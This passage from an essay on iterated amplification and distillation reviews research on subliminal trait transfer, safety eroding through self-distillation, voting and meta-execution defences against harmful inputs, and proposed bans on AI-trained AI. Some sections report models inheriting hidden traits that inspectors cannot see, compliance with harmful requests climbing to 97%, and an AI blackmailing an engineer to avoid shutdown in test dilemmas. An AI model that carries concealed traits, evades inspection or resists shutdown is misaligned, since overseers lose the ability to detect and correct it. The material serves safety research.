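A student model can also pick up a trait from its teacher that appears nowhere in the training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025; published in Nature in 2026) reported this effect. In the usual experiment, engineers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers (described in Nief, Fu et al., 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The engineers then train a student on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats, and ask for its favourite animal. Some students reply that they love cats.

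Vo, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) that Cloud and colleagues filtered out between 23% and 38% of the number data and trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect also appeared when students were trained on computer code or written reasoning. In these experiments, it appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or from models that behaved alike.

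Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain the need for a shared base. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. So learning the teacher's numbers can also pull the student towards whatever else the teacher learned.

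Iterated amplification can easily meet this condition, whether engineers train one model continuously or start each student from the same older model. Having a person, H, write the answers in every round gives some protection. If the predictor H′ writes them instead, and came from the same base as the student, it could pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading its answers.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when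 they removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen during training, with the rank 32 student mentioning wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

A large developer that trained all of a student's weights might therefore never see the effect. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Switching to a different base model isn't a reliable fix either, because Aden-Ali and colleagues found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different designs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also calls the effect brittle, but it covers only teachers and students that start from the same weights.

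König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the transfer of unwanted behaviour rather than harmless preferences for animals. They altered teachers' internal activations, trained students only on harmless answers, and tested the students with 100 harmful requests. A Llama student picked up 25% to 32% of its teacher's unwanted behaviour once the alteration was strong enough, and a Qwen student picked up to 61%.

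There may be a way to block such transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, from October 2026, observes that different sets of lessons change a student's weights in different ways, while a hidden trait adds nearly the same small change each time. Its method looks for that common change, so it can detect and prevent the transfer without knowing what the trait is.

### Ten generations of owls

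Cloud and colleagues studied a single teacher and student, but Vo and colleagues studied chains of ten students. For each chain, they trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers the teacher generated, and had that student generate the numbers for the next one. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. The base model, without this training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

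The trait was fading and becoming harder to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth students never mentioned owls, so an inspector who read only their answers would have found no sign of the trait. However, the students' internal activations still leaned towards those of the owl-loving teachers on all 20 test questions. Adding the internal difference between a tenth student and the untrained model to the untrained model made it talk about owls, even without the instructions.

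These three chains were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers because their output passed the filter unusually often, and a fourth chain ended because its teacher produced hardly any usable numbers. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

Traits also usually fade or stay level in ordinary imitation, where the training data can show the trait openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, and trained each generation on its predecessor's output. When the output consisted of documents, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was sensitive to tiny changes in the amount of data and usually made the writing less coherent.

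When Roe and colleagues kept training a single model and taught it to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model, traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. Traits mostly didn't grow stronger when each generation started again from the original model. This is a reason to prefer separate generations over continuous training, although Christiano's overseer wouldn't automatically favour the newest answers. It might favour them in practice if the copies advising H shared the trait.

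### Fifty rounds at 99%

Even a small risk of losing alignment in each round can add up. If each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that alignment survives fifty rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. After 69 rounds, it is about 0.5. For alignment to survive fifty rounds with probability 0.95, each round would need to preserve it with probability of about 0.999.

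Rounds are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chance that another fails. That is unlikely here, because the same people use the same training method every time. If the only risk is a 1% chance that the method has a flaw that ruins every round, the probability that alignment survives fifty rounds is 0.99, the same as for one round. In the worst case, where no two rounds would fail together, it falls to 0.50. A developer who knows only that each round has a 1% chance of failing can't narrow the probability beyond the range 0.50 to 0.99.

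The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same as models become more capable, but a more capable student may be better at hiding a fault. If the chance of failure is 0.25% in each of the first ten rounds and doubles every ten rounds, reaching 4% in the last ten, the probability of completing all fifty without a failure is about 0.46.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a failure. If inspectors caught half of the bad students before they became teachers, and engineers trained replacements, the probability that alignment survives would rise to about 0.78. The fading of traits might also help, but it can't be relied on to remove a goal that training keeps rewarding.

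Nobody has measured the chance that alignment survives a single round, so 0.61 is only an illustration. Success in one round, or even ten, is weak evidence that alignment would survive fifty, because ten successes in a row are quite likely even if each round has a 5% chance of failing.

### Voting against failures

Amplification also adds risk within a round, because H relies on many answers. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply, and one is enough to spoil H's answer, H's chance of going wrong is nearly 10%. In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three systems each propose an answer and discuss the options, then vote for every answer they approve of. The group picks at random among the answers with the most approval. If two good systems can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two of the three go wrong.

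The table shows what happens when three amplified systems vote, each with ten copies whose failures are independent.

| Chance that one copy fails | Chance that one amplified system fails | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.35% | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

Voting cancels the extra risk from amplification only if a copy fails less than about 0.35% of the time. If the failure rate starts at 1%, the group is still less reliable than a single copy, and the next round lowers reliability further. With a starting rate of 0.1%, every round can make the system both more capable and more reliable.

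Voting works well for arithmetic because there is only one right answer, but open questions may have many. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each system picking at random. If the systems with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Long plans are harder, because the group may commit to one system's plan and then need the others to continue it if that system fails. So the systems must be able to build a shared plan, which takes time away from the work.

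A bad system that is much smarter than the other two could also steer the vote towards options whose dangers the others miss. The three systems must be able to fail separately. If they all run the same weights and each gets a certain question wrong 90% of the time, voting raises the failure rate on that question to about 97%.

### Inputs that break the model

Security amplification, another of Christiano's proposals from 2016, aims to make harmful inputs harder to find, even if nobody knows what they are. In his version, called meta-execution, no copy of the AI reads the whole input. One copy sees a single word, another is told that a sentence contains several words that other copies can explain, and together they work out the sentence's meaning.

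Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, if an attacker typed the phrase, no copy would see it whole. The attacker would instead have to design a situation that leads the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies could make this harder by varying their wording at random.

An argument that is persuasive but wrong is harder to defend against, because at some point the copies have to judge it. Christiano suggested that they could first decide on a general test for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, then apply it to the argument. Some arguments might still pass every test the copies could devise. He wasn't sure whether to count that as a weakness, since it is hard to say what would then make the argument wrong.

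Eric Langlois won $3,000 for objecting to the whole scheme on the grounds that the system could still run any program even if each copy is safe with its own small piece of the input. He compared this to a hacking technique in which the attacker can't change a program's code but can control the order in which parts of it run, which is often enough to make the program do anything. A malicious question could work the same way, with each copy innocently carrying out one step. William Saunders added that copies who see very little are also less likely to notice an attack. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still thought the general approach plausible.

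Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that the model inherited from people. It does nothing about a hidden goal that arose during training, and Christiano said it can't protect an overseer from the student the overseer is training. That protection still depends on informed oversight.

A commenter on the prize announcement argued that H can't split tasks finely enough to keep the system aligned while also leaving them large enough to get the best results. Christiano replied that he was only trying to match particular ways of training AI, such as reinforcement learning, not every skill a model could learn from people. He was willing to let a less careful developer do better, at least on translation.

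## What experiments have shown

Christiano hoped that experiments would settle several of these disagreements. The first one ran the whole loop, but on puzzles and without a person.

### The loop on five puzzles

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles with exact answers so they could check how well the loop had worked. One involves a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. The model is given where a single shuffle sends each item and must predict where a given item ends up after, for example, 13 shuffles. Another is to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

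A short program took H's place. To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, it queried a copy of the model for the item's position after six, then for where an item starting from there would be after six more, and looked up the last shuffle itself. The program could compute positions after two or three shuffles without the model. Once the model had learned those, the program could use it to compute positions after four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

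Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the correct answers. The loop had no access to the correct answers to whole questions, yet it learned all five puzzles with only modestly more training steps. H′ learned to split questions using between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the puzzle. OpenAI said the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it. The loop needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and the copies had to produce each answer before the student could learn from it. It would have needed more if the student had not trained on each answer about ten times.

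The student was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied, as the ceiling condition requires. Errors carried over from one level to the next because the amplified system needed several correct answers from the student to produce one correct answer. If the student is right about six shuffles 99% of the time, the answer for 13 is right only about 98% of the time. On these puzzles, the errors stayed small enough for the loop to work.

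This was good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside objective. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it couldn't show whether people can split up interesting questions, because a program did the splitting. It also couldn't test alignment, since the program had no values to pass on and every question had a right answer.

### People who see only a piece

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for a relay experiment. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total, and solved four. One player recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read what the others had tried. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line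 mistake in the code was still there at the end. Many chains were short and the players had little practice, so trained teams might do much better.

Ought, a nonprofit research group, worked on the question for longer. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that staff first had people split up tasks and do the pieces, but found that any interesting task needed an enormous number of pieces. In March 2019 they switched to splitting up the work of evaluating answers someone else had produced, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

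In these experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, while two experts could read the whole review. One expert was honest and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound right, although neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge decided which expert's reply was honest.

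By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Players didn't develop good general strategies through practice, and the trees of questions became too large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

Ought also tried to automate the splitting, which is part of the job of H′. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human examples of how to split up numerical estimates, such as the weight of all the world's beards. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Ought described its GPT-2 results as weak evidence that the approach might be promising.

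Ought (2020) then ran a simpler test on 49 claims about film reviews. An expert who had read a review wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best rule for combining 2,722 judgments, accuracy was 55% for the claim alone, 65% with quotations, and 69% with quotations and subclaims. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and two other rules gave 59% and 55% with quotations and subclaims. The results also didn't establish that adding subclaims helped, which is a problem for a method that relies on deeper splitting to improve answers.

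One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence for their real age was scattered through the review, and it was hard to find a short quotation that would correct the mistake. A judge can therefore reason well about a small piece of a text and still get the answer wrong.

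### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied splitting to a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Christiano was one of the team's managers. The team used splitting to train GPT-3, a large language model that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel.

A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one was left. If each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. People wrote sample summaries at each level and chose the better of two summaries by the model, which learned from their choices through reinforcement learning. When they judged a summary of summaries, they read the summaries it was based on rather than the book. Wu and colleagues estimated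 that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and paid two people to read each one. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

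Training at the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on every part and level. The last model trained on everything was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from the lower levels accumulated, and that each round of training gave the higher levels unfamiliar summaries to work from.

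Some mistakes came from splitting the text. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to appear in a chapter's summary.

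They considered their method a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, but they did not attempt the final distillation, in which a student would learn to summarize a whole book in one step. Their study is good evidence that people can supervise work on texts they haven't read if a model helps them, but it doesn't show that a student can learn to do the whole task without splitting it.

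### When the model does the splitting

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested splitting questions with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They reversed the roles in Christiano's method by having the model split each question into about nine parts, send a fifth of them to people, and combine the answers.

They tried this on questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions, and 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It fell by about 42 points on another set of advanced science questions. Each figure depends on only a few questions, because the test used 122 questions from eight sources. None of the participants were recruited as experts.

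Splitting did not improve the detection of deception, an important part of an overseer's job. For example, when a conversation was about gardening, the model split up the gardening advice. It did not include a question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the people who answered the parts had no chance to report it. A person in H's position would know the purpose of the exercise and might have asked. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still describes it as an open question which tasks can usefully be split and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they are.

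Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had got wrong, the gain was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. H has the same difficulty with replies from copies of A, since H has to notice which ones are wrong.

### Training on long reasoning

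Companies now routinely train models in a way that resembles part of Christiano's loop. A model receives a problem, for example in mathematics, and writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can also train a successor on the results, so that it immediately gives answers the earlier model reached only after long reasoning.

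Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly when it responds immediately and 70% after ten minutes of reasoning. A successor that learns from the slower answers might get close to 70% immediately, and could do better if it also reasoned for ten minutes. As in iterated amplification, a fast system learns from a slow one, then becomes the starting point for a stronger slow system.

In *LADDER* (2025), a model creates easier versions of a problem it can't solve, then easier versions of those, until it reaches some it can solve. It then learns from the easy problems and works back up to the hard ones. A program checks the answers by numerical integration, and no person supervises the process. The easier problems in LADDER are practice, whereas the answers to H's subquestions are parts of the answer to the original question.

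*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a series of models that became much better at planning as each new model trained on its predecessors' plans, after a filter removed the invalid ones. The filter acts as an implicit reward. This matters little if the filter only checks whether a plan works, but if users do the filtering by choosing which outputs to keep or publish, developers may find it hard to control what the next model is rewarded for.

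Training a reasoning model differs from Christiano's method mainly because it doesn't include H, whose value judgements the student is meant to learn. The model chooses its own steps, and training reinforces whatever steps lead to an answer the checker accepts. One commenter online argued that the two methods are more similar than this, because a language model has learned to imitate people and so resembles a simulated human reasoning about the question. That comparison works best for the version of Christiano's loop with H′, but even there, H′ learns from a chosen person's transcripts.

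Reasoning models also usually lack an overseer chosen for its trustworthiness. A program that compares final answers can't provide informed oversight, because it can't check whether the model reached them in an acceptable way. Where no program can check the answer, developers can have another model grade it. This resembles the approval version of Christiano's method, but it offers the same protection only if developers have good reason to trust the grader.

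The success of reasoning models is therefore strong evidence that a slow system can teach a fast one, and that repeating the process produces more capable models. It provides much less evidence about whether the fast system keeps the slow one's values, which Yudkowsky doubted.

At least one company uses Christiano's term for its training method. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* describes iterated distillation and amplification as an alignment strategy and a way to get past the limits of human overseers in pursuit of superintelligence. The term alone doesn't show whether a company's method still includes anyone in H's role.

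### Safe models that became unsafe

The commenter who compared reasoning models with iterated amplification also said that sceptics could now look for alignment failures in real systems. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports such a failure in a simpler loop. The teacher was a model that received a short extra remark with each request. The student was the same model without the remark, trained to predict what the teacher would write. After every update, the new model took over both roles.

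The experiment started with two open models of 14 billion parameters and 20 harmful requests, all of which the models refused or answered safely. The additional remarks were harmless, such as a word of praise. On 440 other harmful requests, one model's compliance rose from 26% before training to 94% afterwards, and the other's rose from 31% to 97%. The models' performance in mathematics and in following instructions held up, so an evaluation of ordinary skills would not have revealed the change.

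The effect also appeared when a simulated user praised the model's refusals, and compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. It was more severe in larger models. When the added remark told the model not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

These figures come from the stage of training at which the models scored worst for safety, so they show how bad the effect can get rather than what a typical run would produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have shown that a developer can't assume a model will stay safe just because it started out safe and learned only from itself. They haven't shown that iterated amplification would fail in this way, because their loop was very different from Christiano's. It involved no person and didn't split tasks, the remark didn't make the teacher more capable, and each update used a single answer.

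A person who read every lesson would probably have noticed when the answers to harmful requests became unsafe. Reading the lessons would have been less useful in another of their experiments, where the models trained only on harmless questions. Randomly chosen harmless questions did no damage in early trials, but the researchers found a way to select ones that did, and compliance with harmful requests rose to as much as 83%.

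Roe and colleagues had more reassuring results for separate generations. With enough training data, a trait could persist for at least 20 generations without growing stronger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated one model continuously, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains their different results.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment has tested whether alignment, as opposed to accuracy, survives many rounds of amplification and distillation on tasks that people can't check. Each study left out at least one essential part:

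| Study | Who split the task | Repeated distillation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A program | Yes | Accuracy on puzzles |
| Ought, film reviews | People | No | Accuracy of judgments |
| Wu and colleagues | A program | No | Quality of summaries |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | No | Accuracy of answers |
| Roe and colleagues | Nobody | Yes | Strength of traits |
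| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Nobody | Yes | Compliance with harmful requests |

The last two studies come closest to measuring alignment, but they tested for behaviour that a reader can usually recognise, such as sycophancy or help with a harmful request. A student that gave subtly bad advice about network security would be much harder to catch.

Such a test is difficult to design because researchers who can't check a task also can't tell whether a student has answered it honestly. Ought's experiments suggest a partial solution, in which the researchers have information that they hide from the judges. Researchers could plant a fault in an early model, run the full loop with people who see only small pieces, and check whether the fault survives.

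If H provided 10,000 transcripts in each round, at 15 minutes each, fifty rounds would take 125,000 hours of human work, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. Christiano and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries for a single puzzle and expected realistic tasks to need far more. Even if the planted fault disappeared, researchers would have to assume that the result also held for tasks whose answers they didn't know.

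## Arguments for and against exempting it

Nobody has run the full loop of iterated amplification and distillation, and a broad ban on AI-trained AI would rule it out because each model helps to train the next. Supporters of an exemption ask how researchers would then find out whether the method works. Opponents fear that an exemption would let companies continue the work the ban was meant to stop.

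### What researchers would know when the ban ended

Scher and colleagues think MIRI's proposed halt might have to last for decades. Their conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems, and agreement among experts that the field's methods work for superintelligence. Researchers would have to build up that record during the halt. ControlAI's rule, "No AIs improving AIs", would prohibit iterated amplification and other methods that use AI to improve the training signal. These include debate, in which two models argue and a person judges, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the model in training. Researchers would be left with theory, tools for looking inside models, and whatever people can supervise unaided.

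The halt could also end early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might stay outside the agreement or run a secret project, and that leaders might then consider abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. A government in that position would be much better off with a supervision method researchers had been testing for years.

Opponents can reply that nobody knows how much would be lost by banning iterated amplification, since nobody has shown that it works. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, groups it with debate and recursive reward modelling as methods that may fail on alignment research itself. All three rely on one person being able to judge each small piece of a task correctly. But one piece might be judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, which experts disagree about. Splitting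 a task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often that is true in alignment research. They would need experiments to find out, which is a reason to allow some.

### Alignment training that a broad ban would stop

A literal ban would also forbid work that few people find alarming. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), for example, describes how Anthropic trained models not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the conversations also explained its values, and to about 1% with more data.

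Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well. Claude wrote nearly all of this set. It drafted and revised each user's question, then answered under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution for its models. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Without that final rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%. This process is close to a round of amplification and distillation without H.

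People could write such lessons by hand, but it would be slow. The advice set contained about 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words. At 500 words an hour, one person would need a little over two years of full-time work to write it. The larger set of dilemmas, at 85 million tokens, would take more than 60 years. Kutasov and colleagues also found it important to try many versions of their data, which would multiply the writing time.

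Other researchers have let AI choose the training method as well. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that repairs safety failures with very little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one.

The widest test was Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on public benchmarks, and tried again. For every failure, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times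 larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. That comparison favors the agents, because only they could learn from their results and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The ceiling condition did not hold in a smaller trial, where Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. An automated alignment audit provided the check instead. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the audit, against 72% for the released model with all of Anthropic's alignment training.

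These results are a good argument for a narrower ban but a weaker one for exempting iterated amplification. Chen and colleagues tried to make models behave better while keeping their general ability about the same, whereas Christiano's loop is supposed to raise ability in every round. A legislator could allow AI-written lessons in honesty and still forbid the loop. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that benchmarks can measure, while Christiano had in mind tasks on which benchmarks can't measure performance.

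### A method that raises capability by design

An exemption would permit the growth in ability that the ban is meant to prevent. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what could happen if companies use far more computation to let models think during training. He describes outcomes ranging from a revival of ordinary scaling to recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification.

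Supporters can answer that a ban would make the method safer to use. If the ban held everyone else back, an exempt laboratory could use the strict overseer that Christiano thought uncompetitive. It could also go slowly, keep a person involved in every round, and stop for a year to examine one student model.

But the exempt laboratory would also be the only one allowed to move ahead, so every company would want to qualify. Suppose a company already trains each new programming model on answers that the previous one reached by long reasoning. It could claim the exemption without changing any code, by calling the reasoning "amplification", the training "distillation", and the employee who wrote the instructions "H". The term "iterated amplification and distillation" is already loose enough to allow this, as Deep Cogito's use of it shows.

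A company could also end up with AI doing nearly all the work without meaning to deceive anyone. H might write every answer in the first round, check one in ten by the third, and check one in ten thousand by the sixth. Christiano expected the human role to shrink, so the company could truthfully say it was following his plan. Rules based on who does the work, rather than what the method is called, would make relabelling harder, but a regulator would need enough access to enforce them.

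### Relying on early AI to solve alignment

Besides loopholes, MIRI objects to relying on AI for alignment research. Some companies hope that AI will soon do most of this research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would need a way to get useful work out of unaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

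Iterated amplification requires less of its first models, since A₀ is only expected to answer H's questions, not to invent a theory of alignment. But every model in the chain still has to be aligned, so MIRI's doubt about early systems applies to all of them.

Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that takes over the research would be the last piece of alignment work that people did. He says an AI that could simulate people faithfully might be an exception, because consulting it would be a way to get more human input. HCH is an idealised version of this. But an unfaithful simulation, such as H′, relies on a learned model of people, and that model would itself be part of the system they were trying to align. Conitzer's objection is therefore serious for the version with a learned predictor, but much less so for the version with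 a person in every round.

AI researchers could also mislead people without intending to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten studies that all suggest the next model is safe but share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a safe model passes every test, an unsafe one passes each test half the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If the tests are independent, a model that passes ten of them has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, that figure rises to about 9%. H would face this problem when combining reports from ten copies of one model.

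In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In alignment, the mistake may come to light only after people have deployed a dangerous model.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He thinks AI could do a huge amount of the experimental work, including testing scalable oversight methods and looking for evidence of danger. People could then make the hardest judgements themselves. This seems a reasonable use of AI that is good at running experiments, but it doesn't remove the risk in the example above, where every test was carried out properly and people trusted the total too much.

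### Why MIRI would limit research as well as computing power

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² a little over four years from now. A developer could then match the largest model the treaty allows today without having to report the training run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the yearly rate above.

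*Why a research ban?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that better algorithms are as deadly as better hardware. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer machines, governments would need very intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner.

A recipe for getting more ability out of an old model is an algorithmic advance. Once the laboratory published it, or an employee took it elsewhere, anyone with an old open model could use it without H. This objection to the exemption is stronger than relabelling because it applies even to an honest laboratory.

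The treaty draft divides restricted research into a prohibited class and a controlled class, which may continue if governments monitor it and give an international agency access. An exemption could put iterated amplification in the controlled class and keep the recipes secret, but secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to check the safety results. Research limits are also hard to enforce, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls verification of the research ban one of the weak points in the plan. This is an argument for an exemption, because governments and the agency could at least see what a licensed project was doing.

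### Allowing small or old models

One compromise would permit the loop on small or old models and forbid it at the frontier. MIRI's draft comes fairly close, since only its research limits apply to training runs below 10²² FLOP. Above that, American and Chinese inspectors must agree in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The agency could also allow larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations.

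Much useful research would fit under the lower limit. An H200, the chip that Chen and colleagues used, does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so half an hour of training takes at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and half an hour of training for each would take about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what a single run may use without approval. This total excludes the computation used to run the agents.

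Results from small models would answer only some of the questions. Chen and colleagues succeeded with models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they warn that some failures may appear only in frontier models, or only when a model works on its own for days. A small student model may also pass an honesty test because it isn't capable of hiding anything. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the loss of safety was more severe in larger models.

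Researchers could partly get around this by using a weaker overseer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't. Amateurs could act as H, and experts could grade the results afterwards. If the student's advice on network security stayed honest long after the amateurs had stopped understanding it, that would be real evidence for Christiano's method. It would not show whether the advice would stay honest once the experts stopped understanding it too.

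Failures would be more informative than successes. If a planted fault spread through ten rounds in a small model without the amateurs noticing, few people would want to try the method on a large one. The exception is a loop that stalls, which may only mean that small models make poor helpers.

Old models are a riskier category than small ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance superintelligence just by running. They added that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the best models of late 2026 are much closer to that point. The loop would also make an old model stronger. In the earlier example, ten rounds multiplied a model's capability by about 20, so its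 age would soon be a poor guide to what it could do.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the computation used to run AI as well as to train it. This would directly limit the amplified system, which calls a model many times for each answer. His main worry is AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A student that only answers questions might lack autonomy, at least until someone connected it to tools and gave it a goal.

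### How to judge where the process might lead

The conditions for an exemption depend on what people expect to happen if the loop works very well. Conitzer argues that nobody has a clear framework for predicting this, and describes three levels of outcome. At the first, AI is a much stronger version of today's, which easily hacks computers and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. At the second, it runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the third, it understands the world through concepts that people don't have, so asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

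Better cybersecurity would help at the first level. At the third level, having a person in every round would provide very little protection, because H would approve answers without understanding what was at stake. Christiano hopes that H can always break such a question into parts that a person can understand, but Conitzer doubts that human understanding extends that far.

He also models the decision as a game in which two companies or countries each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process subtracts r, the expected damage, from both players' results. Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r.

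| Expected damage from each process | Best choice for each player | Result if both make that choice |
|---|---|---|
| r below 0.5 | Start | Both gain |
| r between 0.5 and 1 | Start | Both lose |
| r above 1 | Don't start | Neither gains nor loses |

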